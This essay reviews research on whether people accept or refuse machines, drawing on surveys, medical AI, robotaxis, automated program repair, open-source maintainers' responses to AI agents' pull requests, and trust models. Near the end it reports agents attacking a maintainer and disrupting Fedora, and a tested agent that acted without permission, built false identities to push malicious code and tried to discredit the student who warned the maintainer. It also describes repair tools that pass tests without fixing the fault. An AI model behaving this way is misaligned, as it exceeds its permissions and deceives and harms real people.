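Fewer than 20 per cent of people were in the negative group, and the ambivalent and indifferent groups were the largest. When 301 Australians used a virtual assistant to look for a hotel, the ambivalent ones reported more discomfort and anxiety about future interactions than the indifferent ones, which supports the case against a single scale of trust. The "risk" in the table is mostly not physical danger, though, and it may simply be sensible to agree that robots need careful management.

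Yoganathan and colleagues surveyed 950 Americans about their psychological needs to find out what might explain these attitudes. With each one-unit rise in the need for autonomy when using technology, the odds of being in the negative group rather than the positive one rose by a factor of about 1.8. The factor was about 2.3 for the need to deal with human staff and about 2.4 for the need to feel connected to others. The need to feel competent with technology made no detectable difference.

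Loss of control is one reason people dislike robots, but missing the human staff seems to matter at least as much. The survey measured needs and attitudes at the same time and observed no refusals, so it can't show that giving people more control would lead them to accept a robot. Yoganathan and colleagues do cite research by Jörling and others in which customers reacted more positively to a service robot they could control, partly because they took some responsibility for bad outcomes.

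### Who answers for a mistake

People may turn down treatment from a machine because, if it makes a mistake, they may have to work out whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is at fault. With a surgeon, they know whom to complain to. This reason is hard to separate from a simple wish for good treatment.

The closest evidence is an experiment led by the political scientist Ana Bracic, described in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now*. In December 2024, 3,000 US adults each evaluated 12 imaginary medical visits that used AI for diagnosis. They saw the visits in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The visits varied in six features, including the AI's accuracy, whether a clinician was present, and whether a regulator or hospital had approved the system.

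Accuracy had the largest effect on whether people would choose a visit. An AI that performed at or above specialist level raised the probability by up to 32.5 per cent, and the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4 per cent. People also preferred systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, certified by the Mayo Clinic or validated by a local hospital.

Because the descriptions gave the AI's accuracy separately, people must have valued the clinician for something else. They may have wanted someone to hold responsible, someone who might catch the AI's errors, or a person to talk to. An experiment on responsibility would have to keep the accuracy and the staff the same and change only who had to compensate the patient for a mistake. Every visit in Bracic's experiment involved AI, so the results show which kinds of AI people prefer but not how many would refuse AI altogether.

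In a UT Austin survey of 8,567 Americans, 24.7 per cent said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 16.1 per cent would be comfortable sharing one with strangers. The driving is the same in both cases, so the difference suggests a related worry about other passengers. A human taxi driver can stop the car or intervene if a passenger becomes threatening, and some people may be more concerned about losing that protection than about the software.

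### The belief that a machine ignores what is particular to oneself

Patients may think a machine treats everybody as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this concern "uniqueness neglect". In studies with real and hypothetical choices, they found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it.

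The researchers then tested whether uniqueness neglect was the cause. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. If that belief was what put people off, the resistance should disappear when it no longer applied, and Longoni and colleagues found that it did in three situations:

- when they presented the AI's care as personalised to the patient;
- when people chose care for somebody else;
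- when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

The first of these is the best evidence, because it changes what the AI takes into account while leaving the AI in charge. Keeping a human provider could just as easily work because it gives patients someone to talk to or hold responsible. People who choose for somebody else may worry less about every kind of risk.

Three of the studies also examined whether people would accept an AI that was better than the human. Participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale. Provider X was always human, while provider Y was either another human or a computer. Y was as accurate as X, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. A score above 4 meant a preference for Y. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew attention to the average scores when Y was a computer that outperformed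 the human:

| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above the midpoint of 4, so people on average preferred the better computer to the worse human. Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that each was reliably above it, although the lower limit for skin cancer screening by the slightly better computer was only 4.07. They had to assume that every condition had the same number of participants. Accuracy affected the scores two to three times as much as whether Y was a human or a computer.

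Longoni and her co-authors had concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it was superior. They based this on a different comparison, in which people favoured a superior computer less strongly than they favoured an equally superior human. Both statements are true of the same data. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni, Bonezzi and their co-author explained that they had never claimed that people always reject AI. Patients weigh their dislike of it against other considerations, such as cost and performance, and a large enough advantage can outweigh the dislike.

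The original abstract also says that people were less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was automated, which is harder to defend. If that were true, greater accuracy should have changed people's preferences less when the provider was a computer than when it was a human, but Pezzo and Beckstead point out that the analysis found no such interaction.

Later studies confirm that people discount medical advice from AI, but suggest other causes. Reis, Reis and Kunde gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and changed only its stated source. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they were told it came from an AI. The same happened when they were told it came from an AI and a human physician together. This fits poorly with the finding that resistance disappears when the AI only supports a human. The two studies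 used different designs, so it is unclear whether the physician's exact role explains the discrepancy.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand to them, while people wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes experiments by Gaczek and others in which anxiety about health increased resistance. Telling participants how many satisfied customers recommended the service reduced this effect.

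None of these later studies repeats the tests of uniqueness neglect, so the preference for human providers is better supported than the explanation Longoni and her co-authors gave for it.

### Self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis are a useful case outside the laboratory because passengers trust the machine with their lives. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten American adults had never ridden in one by February 2026. That figure is not a refusal rate, since the cars run only on some American roads and most people have never had the chance to refuse a ride.

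The motorists' organisation AAA has surveyed Americans about their fear of self-driving cars for several years. The share who were afraid was 54 per cent in 2021, 55 per cent in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024 (Teslarati, 2024). AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* reports that about six in ten were afraid in the 2025 survey, and that 13 per cent said they would trust the technology, up from 9 per cent the year before. The 2025 poll questioned 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. If the earlier samples were about as large, the rise in 2023 is too big to be chance, but the fall between 2024 and 2025 could be chance.

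In the same poll, 53 per cent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Only 13 per cent trusted the technology, so at least a third of respondents neither trusted it nor ruled out using it. This fits the familiar gap between trusting a system and relying on it, although the poll recorded only what people said, not whether they rode.

In a poll described in a press report on TechYes, about a third of respondents said they would not take a robotaxi for any amount of money, and 32 per cent said they would still prefer a human driver if robotaxis were safe and cheaper. If those answers are sincere, these people are not weighing their dislike against other advantages in the way Longoni and Bonezzi describe. But the poll is weak evidence, because respondents gave up nothing by refusing a hypothetical sum and the report is second-hand.

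### Does experience lower fear, or do the unafraid ride first?

Companies that sell robots tend to hope that fear will fade as people get used to them. Hexagon draws this conclusion from its survey. British adults were the least likely to have seen or used a robot (30 per cent) and the most likely to worry that something might go wrong (52 per cent). Chinese adults were the most likely to have seen or used one (75 per cent) and the most excited about robots.

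Hexagon's other figures fit the theory less well. In China, 44 per cent of adults were worried, the same as in Germany and only a point below the United States and Brazil. If exposure were the main influence on worry, China should have been near the bottom of the table, as South Korea was with 29 per cent. Countries also differ in other ways, such as what kinds of robots they have and how readily people admit to worry in a survey.

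Yoganathan and colleagues used the European interviews for a more careful comparison of people who had used robots with people who had not, adjusting for age, sex, education, occupation and internet use. On a five-point scale, the experienced group's attitude was more favourable by 0.47 points in 2012, 0.43 in 2014 and 0.39 in 2017. This is a moderate difference, a little over a third of the standard deviation.

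The adjustment removes only the differences the researchers measured. Two women with the same age, schooling and job may differ in how much they like gadgets, and the one who likes them more will probably try a robot sooner and rate it more highly. The researchers surveyed each person once, so the results cannot show whether anyone's attitude changed.

In the Australian experiment with the virtual assistant, Yoganathan and colleagues report that participants were more comfortable after the interaction than their earlier attitudes implied. But they measured attitudes beforehand with the four statements about robots, and comfort afterwards with different questions on a different scale, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show that anybody became more comfortable.

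The evidence that experience reduces fear is no better for robotaxis. Matthew Conde of AAA thinks fears may subside once people have ridden in a self-driving car. He describes his own trip as exciting, but he had learned how the car's sensors worked before he got in. The AAA Foundation found that, nationally, comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell between 2019 and 2025 while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose, so people did not turn against automated transport in general.

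Riding can't have changed these national figures much. If 5 per cent of adults have ridden, and all of them were afraid before and lost their fear by riding, the share of Americans who are afraid would have fallen by only five points. Any larger change must come from what people see on the street or in the news, and news can raise fear as easily as lower it. Greg Brannon of AAA pointed to high-profile crashes when fear rose in 2023 and stayed high.

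Comparing cities with and without robotaxis would help, but residents of cities with the service might already have been less afraid, because companies prefer to start where they expect a welcome. Researchers would have to survey the same residents before and after the service arrived. They could learn more by offering free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and measuring fear in both halves, though this would leave out people too frightened to volunteer. Until someone runs such a study, the safest conclusion is that people with experience of robots like them more, and that an unknown part of the difference existed beforehand.

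### What a refusal costs

Some of these refusals do very little harm. A patient who doesn't want a robot to stroke her arm for comfort loses nothing she values by refusing. But if she refuses to let it wash her and no nurse is free, she stays dirty and may get a skin infection. The students in the mock ward made much the same distinction when they objected to touch they thought unnecessary.

Choosing a human doctor does no harm when the doctor is as accurate as the AI and as easy to see, but it does when the AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI finds 95 of every 100 skin cancers and the available doctor finds 90. For every 100 patients with skin cancer who insist on the doctor, five more will have their cancer missed. This holds even for patients who believe their case is special, if the AI was tested on similar patients. But if the developers tested it only on people with pale skin, a patient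 with dark skin has good reason to doubt that the figure of 95 applies to her. Participants in Bracic's experiment seem to have understood this, since they preferred AI trained on representative data.

It is less reasonable to reject an algorithm just because nobody can explain how it reached its answer. Cadario and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand their doctor's reasoning, so a patient who switches to the doctor may only be exchanging one judgement they don't understand for another. A patient who accepts the machine because a clinician is in the room may be relying on checks that nobody carries out. Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on Bracic's study, warns in Wadley's article that clinicians will not always have the time or skill to supervise the AI.

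How much people lose by refusing a robotaxi depends mostly on their other options. Someone who owns a car and drives well can wait for more evidence about crashes and hacking and lose almost nothing. If a blind man in a town with no evening buses refuses, he has to give up the journey or accept a lift from whoever is available, and that driver may be more dangerous than the robotaxi.

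## Do people accept repairs made by machines?

The woman with the wheelchair has to decide whether to accept a repair, but most of the evidence so far comes from guidance, medical care and transport. Repair is easiest to study in software. A fix is text, so an experimenter can show two programmers the same fix, tell one that a human wrote it and the other that a machine did, and compare their decisions. Many projects also keep public records of the changes they accepted and refused.

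### How software repairs software

Automated program repair is software that writes fixes for faults in other software. Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, describe how a well-known repair program called GenProg does this. It needs the faulty program and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the output the program should produce. The process then has four steps:

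1. Find the fault. GenProg uses the tests to narrow the search to the pieces of code where the program goes wrong.
2. Generate a fix. It inserts a line of code, deletes one or replaces one, and borrows the new lines from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Test the fix. If the changed program fails any test, GenProg tries another change. If the program passes them all, GenProg outputs the result.
4. Have a person approve it. A programmer usually reads the old and new code side by side, with the differences highlighted, and accepts or rejects the change.

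The last step matters because a fix can pass every test and still be wrong. Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, give the example of a small function that copies a chosen number of characters from one list to another. If either list is too short, the function reads or writes past its end and crashes. The function passes two of the three available tests, which set the number to three. The third test sets it to four, and the function crashes when it should copy three. A repair program can make the function pass all three tests by making it stop after three characters, whatever number the user chose. Someone who later tries to copy five characters between two long lists will get only three, and lists shorter than three characters will still cause a crash.

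Researchers call a software fix plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it repairs the fault. A plausible fix can still be incorrect, so a programmer may be right to reject one.

### Does it matter who wrote the fix?

Alarcon and colleagues paid 51 programmers $50 each to review five fixes to programs written in C. They told some participants that the fixes came from GenProg and the others that they came from "Bill", an experienced programmer at a local government contractor. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, participants rated Bill's fixes 5.0 and GenProg's 4.0. They said they would use 76 per cent of Bill's fixes but only 41 per cent of GenProg's.

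Alarcon and colleagues describe this as a bias against automated repair, but the two groups read different code. The Bill group read real human fixes, and the GenProg group read real GenProg fixes. Both kinds mended the same faults and passed the tests, but programmers could have preferred the human fixes because they were better. GenProg aims only to pass the tests, so its changes often look odd, and a human may notice other faults along the way. Participants' comments suggest they noticed a difference in the code. They made 90 negative remarks about how GenProg's fixes would perform, compared with 42 about Bill's, and 81 about how hard GenProg's fixes were to follow, compared with 53 about Bill's.

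One part of the experiment does isolate the effect of the label, because participants said how much they would trust Bill or GenProg before they saw any code. According to the paper, they already favoured Bill. However, answers to the four questions in that first questionnaire were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.45, when researchers usually want at least 0.7). Trust also fell in both groups after people read the fixes, from an average of 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

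The samples were also small enough for a single fix to distort the results. Alarcon and colleagues varied whether each fix had explanatory comments at the top. For one minor human fix, every participant who saw it without comments said they would use it, compared with only 35 per cent of those who saw it with comments. The researchers dropped that fix from the analysis and found no effect of comments in the rest.

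Alarcon and colleagues, who include Ryan, describe an earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2019) in which everyone read the same fixes by GenProg, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Trust in the supposed human fell after people read the fixes, while trust in GenProg stayed about the same. People probably expected a human, but not GenProg, to write code that looked human, so they trusted the supposed human less when the code didn't.

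The two experiments' results are consistent if programmers mostly judge the code against what they expect from its author. GenProg's odd fixes did badly under a human's name in the first experiment and against real human fixes in the second. Neither result shows that programmers refuse good fixes simply because a machine wrote them.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, ran a larger test of the label. They put 37 computer science students in a brain scanner with an eye tracker and showed them 60 real changes to C and C++ programs. Before each change, the students saw a photograph of a man or a woman, or a computer avatar that stood for an automated repair tool. They then had 25 seconds to read the change and accept or reject it. Humans had written all the changes, and the researchers swapped the labels between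 two versions of the experiment, so different students saw the same change under different labels.

Students accepted 78.0 per cent of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7 per cent of those they thought a man had written and 84.4 per cent of those they thought a woman had written. The three rates differed significantly (*p* < 0.05), and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are about 4 percentage points less likely to accept a machine's change than a human's. But most of that gap comes from the high acceptance rate for women. The gap between machines and men was less than 2 points, which chance could easily produce with roughly 570 decisions under each label.

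Afterwards, the researchers asked the students to compare the supposedly machine-written changes with the human ones. The students made 23 comments that the machine's changes were worse, for instance harder to read, and eight that they were better. Humans had written all the changes, so the differences the students described did not exist. The students criticised code attributed to a machine but accepted it almost as often as code attributed to a man, much as people elsewhere criticise a robot and then follow its instructions. Being asked for a comparison may have encouraged the criticism, because it led the students to look back for a difference.

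A smaller study by some of the same researchers shows that a label can change how people check a fix without changing their decision. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten students to review six fixes to a program for drawing charts, allowing up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly put an algorithm's name on three of the fixes and a human's name on the other three. The students spent almost the same time on both kinds, about 350 seconds, but they looked more at the code when they thought a human had written the fix and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

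That is a sensible way to check a repair program if its code is hard to follow, but less sensible if the program has merely found a way to pass the tests, as with the copying function. The students rated the human-labelled fixes as more readable and better in style, but they thought the machine-labelled fixes were better overall and said they would be more comfortable giving the machine a critical task. Bertram and colleagues point out that Ryan's student programmers also found machine fixes more trustworthy, and suggest that young people with little working experience may trust automation more readily.

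| Experiment | Same code under both labels? | Accepted when labelled machine | Accepted when labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues | No | 41% (would use it) | 76% (would use it) |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | 78% | 80% (man), 84% (woman) |
| Bertram and colleagues | Yes | 60% | 52% |

The large gap appears only where the code differed. The experiment by Bertram and colleagues had only about 30 decisions under each label, so it could have missed a bias of 15 points in either direction. Huang's result is more precise, but the students had less than half a minute per change, and their mistakes wouldn't break anyone's program. Professional programmers who have to deal with the consequences might be more suspicious of the label or ignore it.

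### What programmers say they want from a machine's fix

In June 2021, Noller and colleagues surveyed software professionals about what would make them trust automated repair. They analysed the answers of 103 people, most of them developers. Of these, 72 per cent were willing to review fixes from a machine, and only 7 per cent were reluctant. But the same share, 72 per cent, would look at no more than five suggested fixes before losing interest, and another 22 per cent would look at up to ten. Most would wait no longer than an hour for the machine to finish.

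The developers surveyed wanted evidence more than interaction. Ninety-three per cent said extra tests would increase their trust, while 71 of the 103 wanted little interaction with the repair program after giving it what it needed. Noller and colleagues conclude that developers will fully trust a fix only after a person has reviewed it by hand. That goes further than their survey results support, since only ten people named manual inspection when asked what else would raise their trust. But the question was open-ended, and some of the others may have thought the answer too obvious to write down.

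The researchers then tested whether existing repair programs could meet these demands. They gave five programs an hour for each of 60 real faults and looked for a correct fix among the first ten suggestions. GenProg produced plausible fixes for six faults, but no correct ones. The best program correctly fixed two faults without being told where they were. With that information, the best result was eight.

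A developer who refused to use these tools under those conditions would have lost very little, so the low uptake of program repair at the time is poor evidence of disuse. These tools also predate today's AI coding agents, and their failure rates don't carry over to newer systems.

Some companies had better results with narrower tools. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, cite Facebook's experience with GetaFix, which learns from past fixes by the company's own programmers. Developers accepted 42 per cent of one set of 250 suggestions exactly as the tool wrote them. The figure is 61 per cent counting cases where they adopted a lower-ranked suggestion or wrote the same fix in a different style. Learning from past human fixes may have helped by making the suggestions look familiar, which would fit the finding that programmers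 object to code that looks strange.

### Can reviewers tell a wrong fix from a right one?

If a person has to approve each fix, safety depends on that person's judgement. Papotti and her co-authors tested this judgement in 72 master's students in computer science at a university in Amsterdam. The students saw seven real security faults, each with four or five fixes from different repair programs. Experts had already classified each fix as correct, partially correct or wrong. A partially correct fix closed the security hole but might break something else.

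The students recognised wrong fixes more easily than correct ones. The paper reports that on average they identified 43 per cent of wrong fixes and 24 per cent of correct ones, although its detailed counts suggest that they identified about two thirds of the wrong fixes. Either way, they were cautious, and called most correct fixes wrong or only partially correct. If reviewers like these were free to reject any fix, they would accept few bad ones but would also reject many good ones.

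The students in the experiment had to adopt one fix for each fault, and three of the seven faults had no fully correct fix on offer. Wrong fixes therefore made up 55 per cent of all choices, but this figure is a poor guide to what reviewers would accept if they could refuse. It is fairer to look at the four faults with at least one correct fix. For these, the students chose a correct fix 51 per cent of the time, a partially correct one 18 per cent and a wrong one 31 per cent. Random picks would have been correct about 36 per cent of the time, so the students' judgement helped, but not by much. Few of them had any experience of security testing.

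In the second half of the experiment, the researchers told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their minds. This was true for one group, but for the other the tool was an ordinary repair program. In both groups, more students then chose the supposed specialist's fixes. Relying on the true information was no safer than relying on the false, because the real security tool had produced a correct fix for only one of the seven faults. In the group told the truth, students switched from one wrong fix to another 36 times and from a correct fix to a wrong one 17 times.

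Papotti and colleagues attribute this to authority bias, the tendency to defer to a supposed expert. The students may also have been reasoning sensibly from poor information, since a specialist tool ought to be better at its speciality and nobody told them that this one usually failed. The researchers also taught the students' course, so the students could have read the announcement as a hint. In either case, a reassuring description led them to drop correct judgements. A customer who had noticed a loose bolt might do the same if a repair company called its robot a "certified wheelchair specialist".

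### Changes from AI agents in real projects

Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can read the code and suggest changes. On GitHub, the main website for such projects, people propose a change by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, then discuss the change and either merge it into the program or close the request. AI coding agents can now write and submit changes with little human help, so researchers can see what maintainers do with machine-written changes to their own programs.

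A refusal rate for agents means little without a human rate to compare it with, because maintainers refuse plenty of human work too. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 82.6 per cent for human pull requests in its sample of 6,149, and *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports 78.9 per cent among 199,343.

Acceptance rates vary greatly between AI agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 83 per cent of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but 45 per cent of those from Copilot. They also accepted documentation and routine maintenance more often than new features or bug fixes. Maintainers may be more careful with bug fixes because a mistake there does more damage, or the agents may be worse at them.

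The 83 per cent for Codex is not proof that maintainers trust it as much as a human. A developer who asks an agent for a change to her own project can check it privately, submit only what she likes and merge it herself. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) supports this caution, finding that the submitter's attributes influence the outcome of a change more than anything else the study measured, for both humans and agents.

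Better comparisons keep the project or the submitter the same. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Li and colleagues found that popular projects accepted pull requests from agents less often than those from humans. Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests made with the agent Claude Code were also accepted less often than human pull requests from the same people in the same projects. The second result is more informative because the submitters' reputations can't explain the gap.

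*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests in the same projects and finds that agents fall behind at the approval stage. Somebody other than the submitter approved 35 per cent of the agents' changes and 53 per cent of the humans'. Projects merged approved changes from both groups at the same rate. If maintainers objected to machine-written code in general, some should have kept blocking it after approval, but the study found no sign of that.

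Pull requests that weren't approved had often been ignored. In one of these projects, crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests carried an automatic comment saying that a crew of AI agents had reviewed them. For 162 of them, that was the only comment from anyone except the submitter. In one example, the comment appeared two minutes after an agent called Devin had submitted its change. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request eight days later for inactivity, so the record of that refusal contains no human judgement.

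Maintainers have also accepted many of the agents' changes. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects, and judged them largely acceptable. About 45 per cent of those that projects accepted needed further changes first, especially to bug fixes, documentation and compliance with the project's own coding standards. Developers used the agent mainly for tidying code, writing documentation and writing tests, where mistakes are usually easy to undo.

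### Why maintainers say no

A maintainer may reject a machine's change because it is bad, because she has no time to check it, because nobody will take responsibility for it later, or because it might be an attack. These objections need different remedies, but a closed pull request looks the same in the data regardless of the reason.

Poor quality is the easiest reason for rejection to document, because it leaves failed tests and critical comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a study that sorted rejected agent changes by reviewers' comments and found that most did not work correctly. But when Ehsani and colleagues classified rejections by hand, they found that most came from reviewers abandoning the change, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. The two studies disagree partly because they examined different rejections. A study limited to changes with comments leaves out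 those that maintainers ignored, so it overstates how often poor quality is the reason.

Some of these reasons have nothing to do with machines. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* cites an older study by Gousios and colleagues of 350 pull requests that projects had closed without merging. Poor coordination and communication mattered more than defects in the code. A human programmer's fix will also be rejected if a colleague made the same fix the day before.

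Workload is a separate objection because it can lead a maintainer to refuse good changes. Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week and needs half an hour to check each change properly. If agents send her forty changes, she can check ten and must leave thirty unread, even if all of them are correct. An agent can now write a change in minutes, but a person still needs about as long as before to check it. Ehsani and colleagues found that larger changes were less likely to be accepted, which fits this account, though larger changes also have more room for mistakes.

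*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* reports that more review activity went with a higher chance of acceptance for pull requests from humans, but a lower chance for those from agents. Perhaps human contributors use the comments to improve the change, and maintainers keep the discussion going because they expect those contributors to return. A long discussion of an agent's pull request may just mean that something is wrong with it. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

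Volunteer projects responded more harshly to AI during 2025 and 2026, and some banned AI-written code altogether. A ban rejects good fixes along with bad ones, but this disuse may still be worth it to a project with too few people to sort them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data across the internet, ended their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security faults. That decision concerned reports, so it is better evidence of an overloaded project than of people refusing machine-written fixes.

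Accountability matters after a change is merged. If a human contributor's fix breaks something next year, the maintainers can ask her why she wrote it that way. An agent may no longer be running by then, and the person who started it may never have read the code. An AI agent also publicly attacked a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib after the project rejected its change, and another agent disrupted the work of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Because of episodes like these, rejecting an agent's change now carries a personal risk, which gives maintainers a reason, largely unrelated to code quality, to avoid agents. Requiring a named person to take responsibility for every change would help with accountability but would not reduce the number of changes waiting for review.

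### A maintainer who refused a harmful change

The last objection is that the change may be meant to do harm. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a case in which that fear was justified. While testing several AI models, it found that some had acted on the live internet without permission. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 separate actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

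In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created false online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer about the code. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit Demir. A maintainer who follows the majority in a discussion could have been misled here, because some of the participants were not real people.

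Demir objected to what the code would do, so this refusal did not depend on a low opinion of machines. The objection would have been just as valid if a human had written the code. A rule that contributors should declare their use of AI offers little protection against an agent that pretends to be several people. Careful reading offers some protection, so the volunteers' workload also affects safety, because a tired volunteer with forty requests to check is more likely to miss the dangerous one.

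A single case can't show how often maintainers catch malicious changes. The institute was investigating its own test and knew where to look, but nobody would record a harmful change that a maintainer had accepted without noticing. The Amsterdam experiment gives some reason for concern, because students gave up correct fixes for wrong ones after hearing one favorable fact about the tool. The wrong fixes in that experiment were honest mistakes, and nobody argued for them.

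### Repairs to physical machines

There is very little evidence about physical repair. No one seems to have run an experiment on aircraft or factory maintenance like the ones on software, in which mechanics would see the same finished repair, labelled as a human's work for some and a machine's for others. There is also no public record of refused physical repairs like the one on GitHub for software. The closest cases are the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and the soldiers in Iraq who left an armed robot unused, but neither case involved a machine that made repairs.

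Studies of software that predicts when a part will wear out wouldn't fill the gap either, because a mechanic who ignores a prediction is only rejecting advice. She still does the repair herself and knows what is inside the machine when she closes the cover. She would give up both if she let a robot do the work.

The software results may only partly apply to physical repairs, because programmers have protections that a wheelchair owner lacks. They can read a fix before it takes effect, run it on a copy of the program, and restore the old version if it fails. If programmers accept machine fixes largely because they can check and reverse them, people should be more reluctant to accept equally good physical repairs from a robot. The experiments in which a faulty robot made odd requests are consistent with this, since participants paid attention to whether they could undo an action.

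A customer may instead rely on the garage or manufacturer behind a robot, much as a patient may rely on a hospital. Her reaction would then depend less on the robot than on who promises to put things right. Maintainers also want to know this about a change that no human will take responsibility for.

Researchers could test this without endangering anybody. They could have skilled mechanics repair two dozen gearboxes to the same standard, except for a known fault left in some, and then randomly label each one as the work of a mechanic or a robot. Professional inspectors would decide which gearboxes to put back into service. The results would show whether the label changes how many good repairs they reject, how many bad ones they pass and where they look. A second version could let the inspectors run each gearbox on a test bench first. If the robot label mattered only when they couldn't do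 that, the best way to reassure the woman with the wheelchair would be to let her watch a test of its brakes before she takes it out.

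## What happens to trust after a machine fails?

Suppose the woman with the wheelchair lets the robot repair it several times. The repairs go well until the robot fits a part badly and the chair rolls off a kerb. Whether she lets the robot repair it again depends on how much weight she gives one failure against several good repairs, and in most experiments people give one failure a lot of weight.

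In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 students build a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students' average trust rose 11.2 points, from 65.3 to 76.5, when the robot brought what they had asked for, then fell 19.5 points, to 57.0, when it failed. Trust also fell after a single failure in Robinette and colleagues' online mazes.

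### Why a failure counts for more

People often learn more about a machine from a failure than from a success. Suppose good repair robots leave 95 in every 100 wheelchairs safe and poor ones leave 70, and a woman thinks the robot repairing her wheelchair is equally likely to be good or poor. One successful repair raises the probability that the robot is good from 50 to 58 per cent, because poor robots usually succeed too. One failed repair lowers it from 50 to 14 per cent, because a poor robot is six times as likely to fail. She can therefore reasonably react much more strongly to a failure than to a success.

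*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes an experiment in which a robot cleared objects such as water bottles and a wine glass from a table while a person watched and could step in. Failures appeared to reduce trust more when it was high, and successes appeared to increase it more when it was low.

The consequences matter as well, since a good repair saves the woman a few days' wait and a bad one may injure her. This is a reason to rely on the robot less, but not to think it fails more often. A questionnaire about trust may reflect both her willingness to rely on the robot and her estimate of how often it fails.

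### The Beta model

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) turned these ideas into a mathematical model to predict a person's trust from the robot's record, because a busy operator can't keep stopping to fill in questionnaires. They based the model on three findings from earlier research. Trust depends on what it was a moment ago, bad experiences usually affect it more than good ones, and it settles as people get used to the machine. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) calls these findings continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

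The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. These work like running tallies of good and bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The weights and the starting values differ from person to person. For an illustration, take someone who starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, and who gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3:

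| Event | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Six successes | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Twelve more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| A second failure | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Twelve more successes | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |

Six successes brought trust to 0.80, but it takes twelve to restore it after one failure. The second failure lowers trust by only half as much as the first, because the tallies are larger and a single event changes them less. Yet it also takes twelve successes to make good. In general, to return to a level of trust *T* after one failure, the robot needs this many successes:

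(weight of a failure / weight of a success) × *T* / (1 − *T*)

If a failure counts three times as much as a success, a robot with a trust of 0.80 needs 3 × 4 = 12 successes to make up for one failure. At 0.90 it needs 27. With equal weights, it would still need four successes to get back to 0.80, so a slow recovery is not enough to show that someone gives failures extra weight.

When trust is already low, a success can change it more than a failure does, because there is little trust left to lose. If the same person started with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, a trust of 0.20, one success would raise it by 0.07 and one failure would lower it by 0.05.

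The model also predicts where trust eventually settles. If the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a person who weights successes and failures equally will settle at a trust of 0.90, but a person who gives failures three times the weight of successes will settle at 0.75. If her trust is meant as an estimate of how often the robot succeeds, it will stay miscalibrated however much of the robot's record she sees.

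### How well does the model fit?

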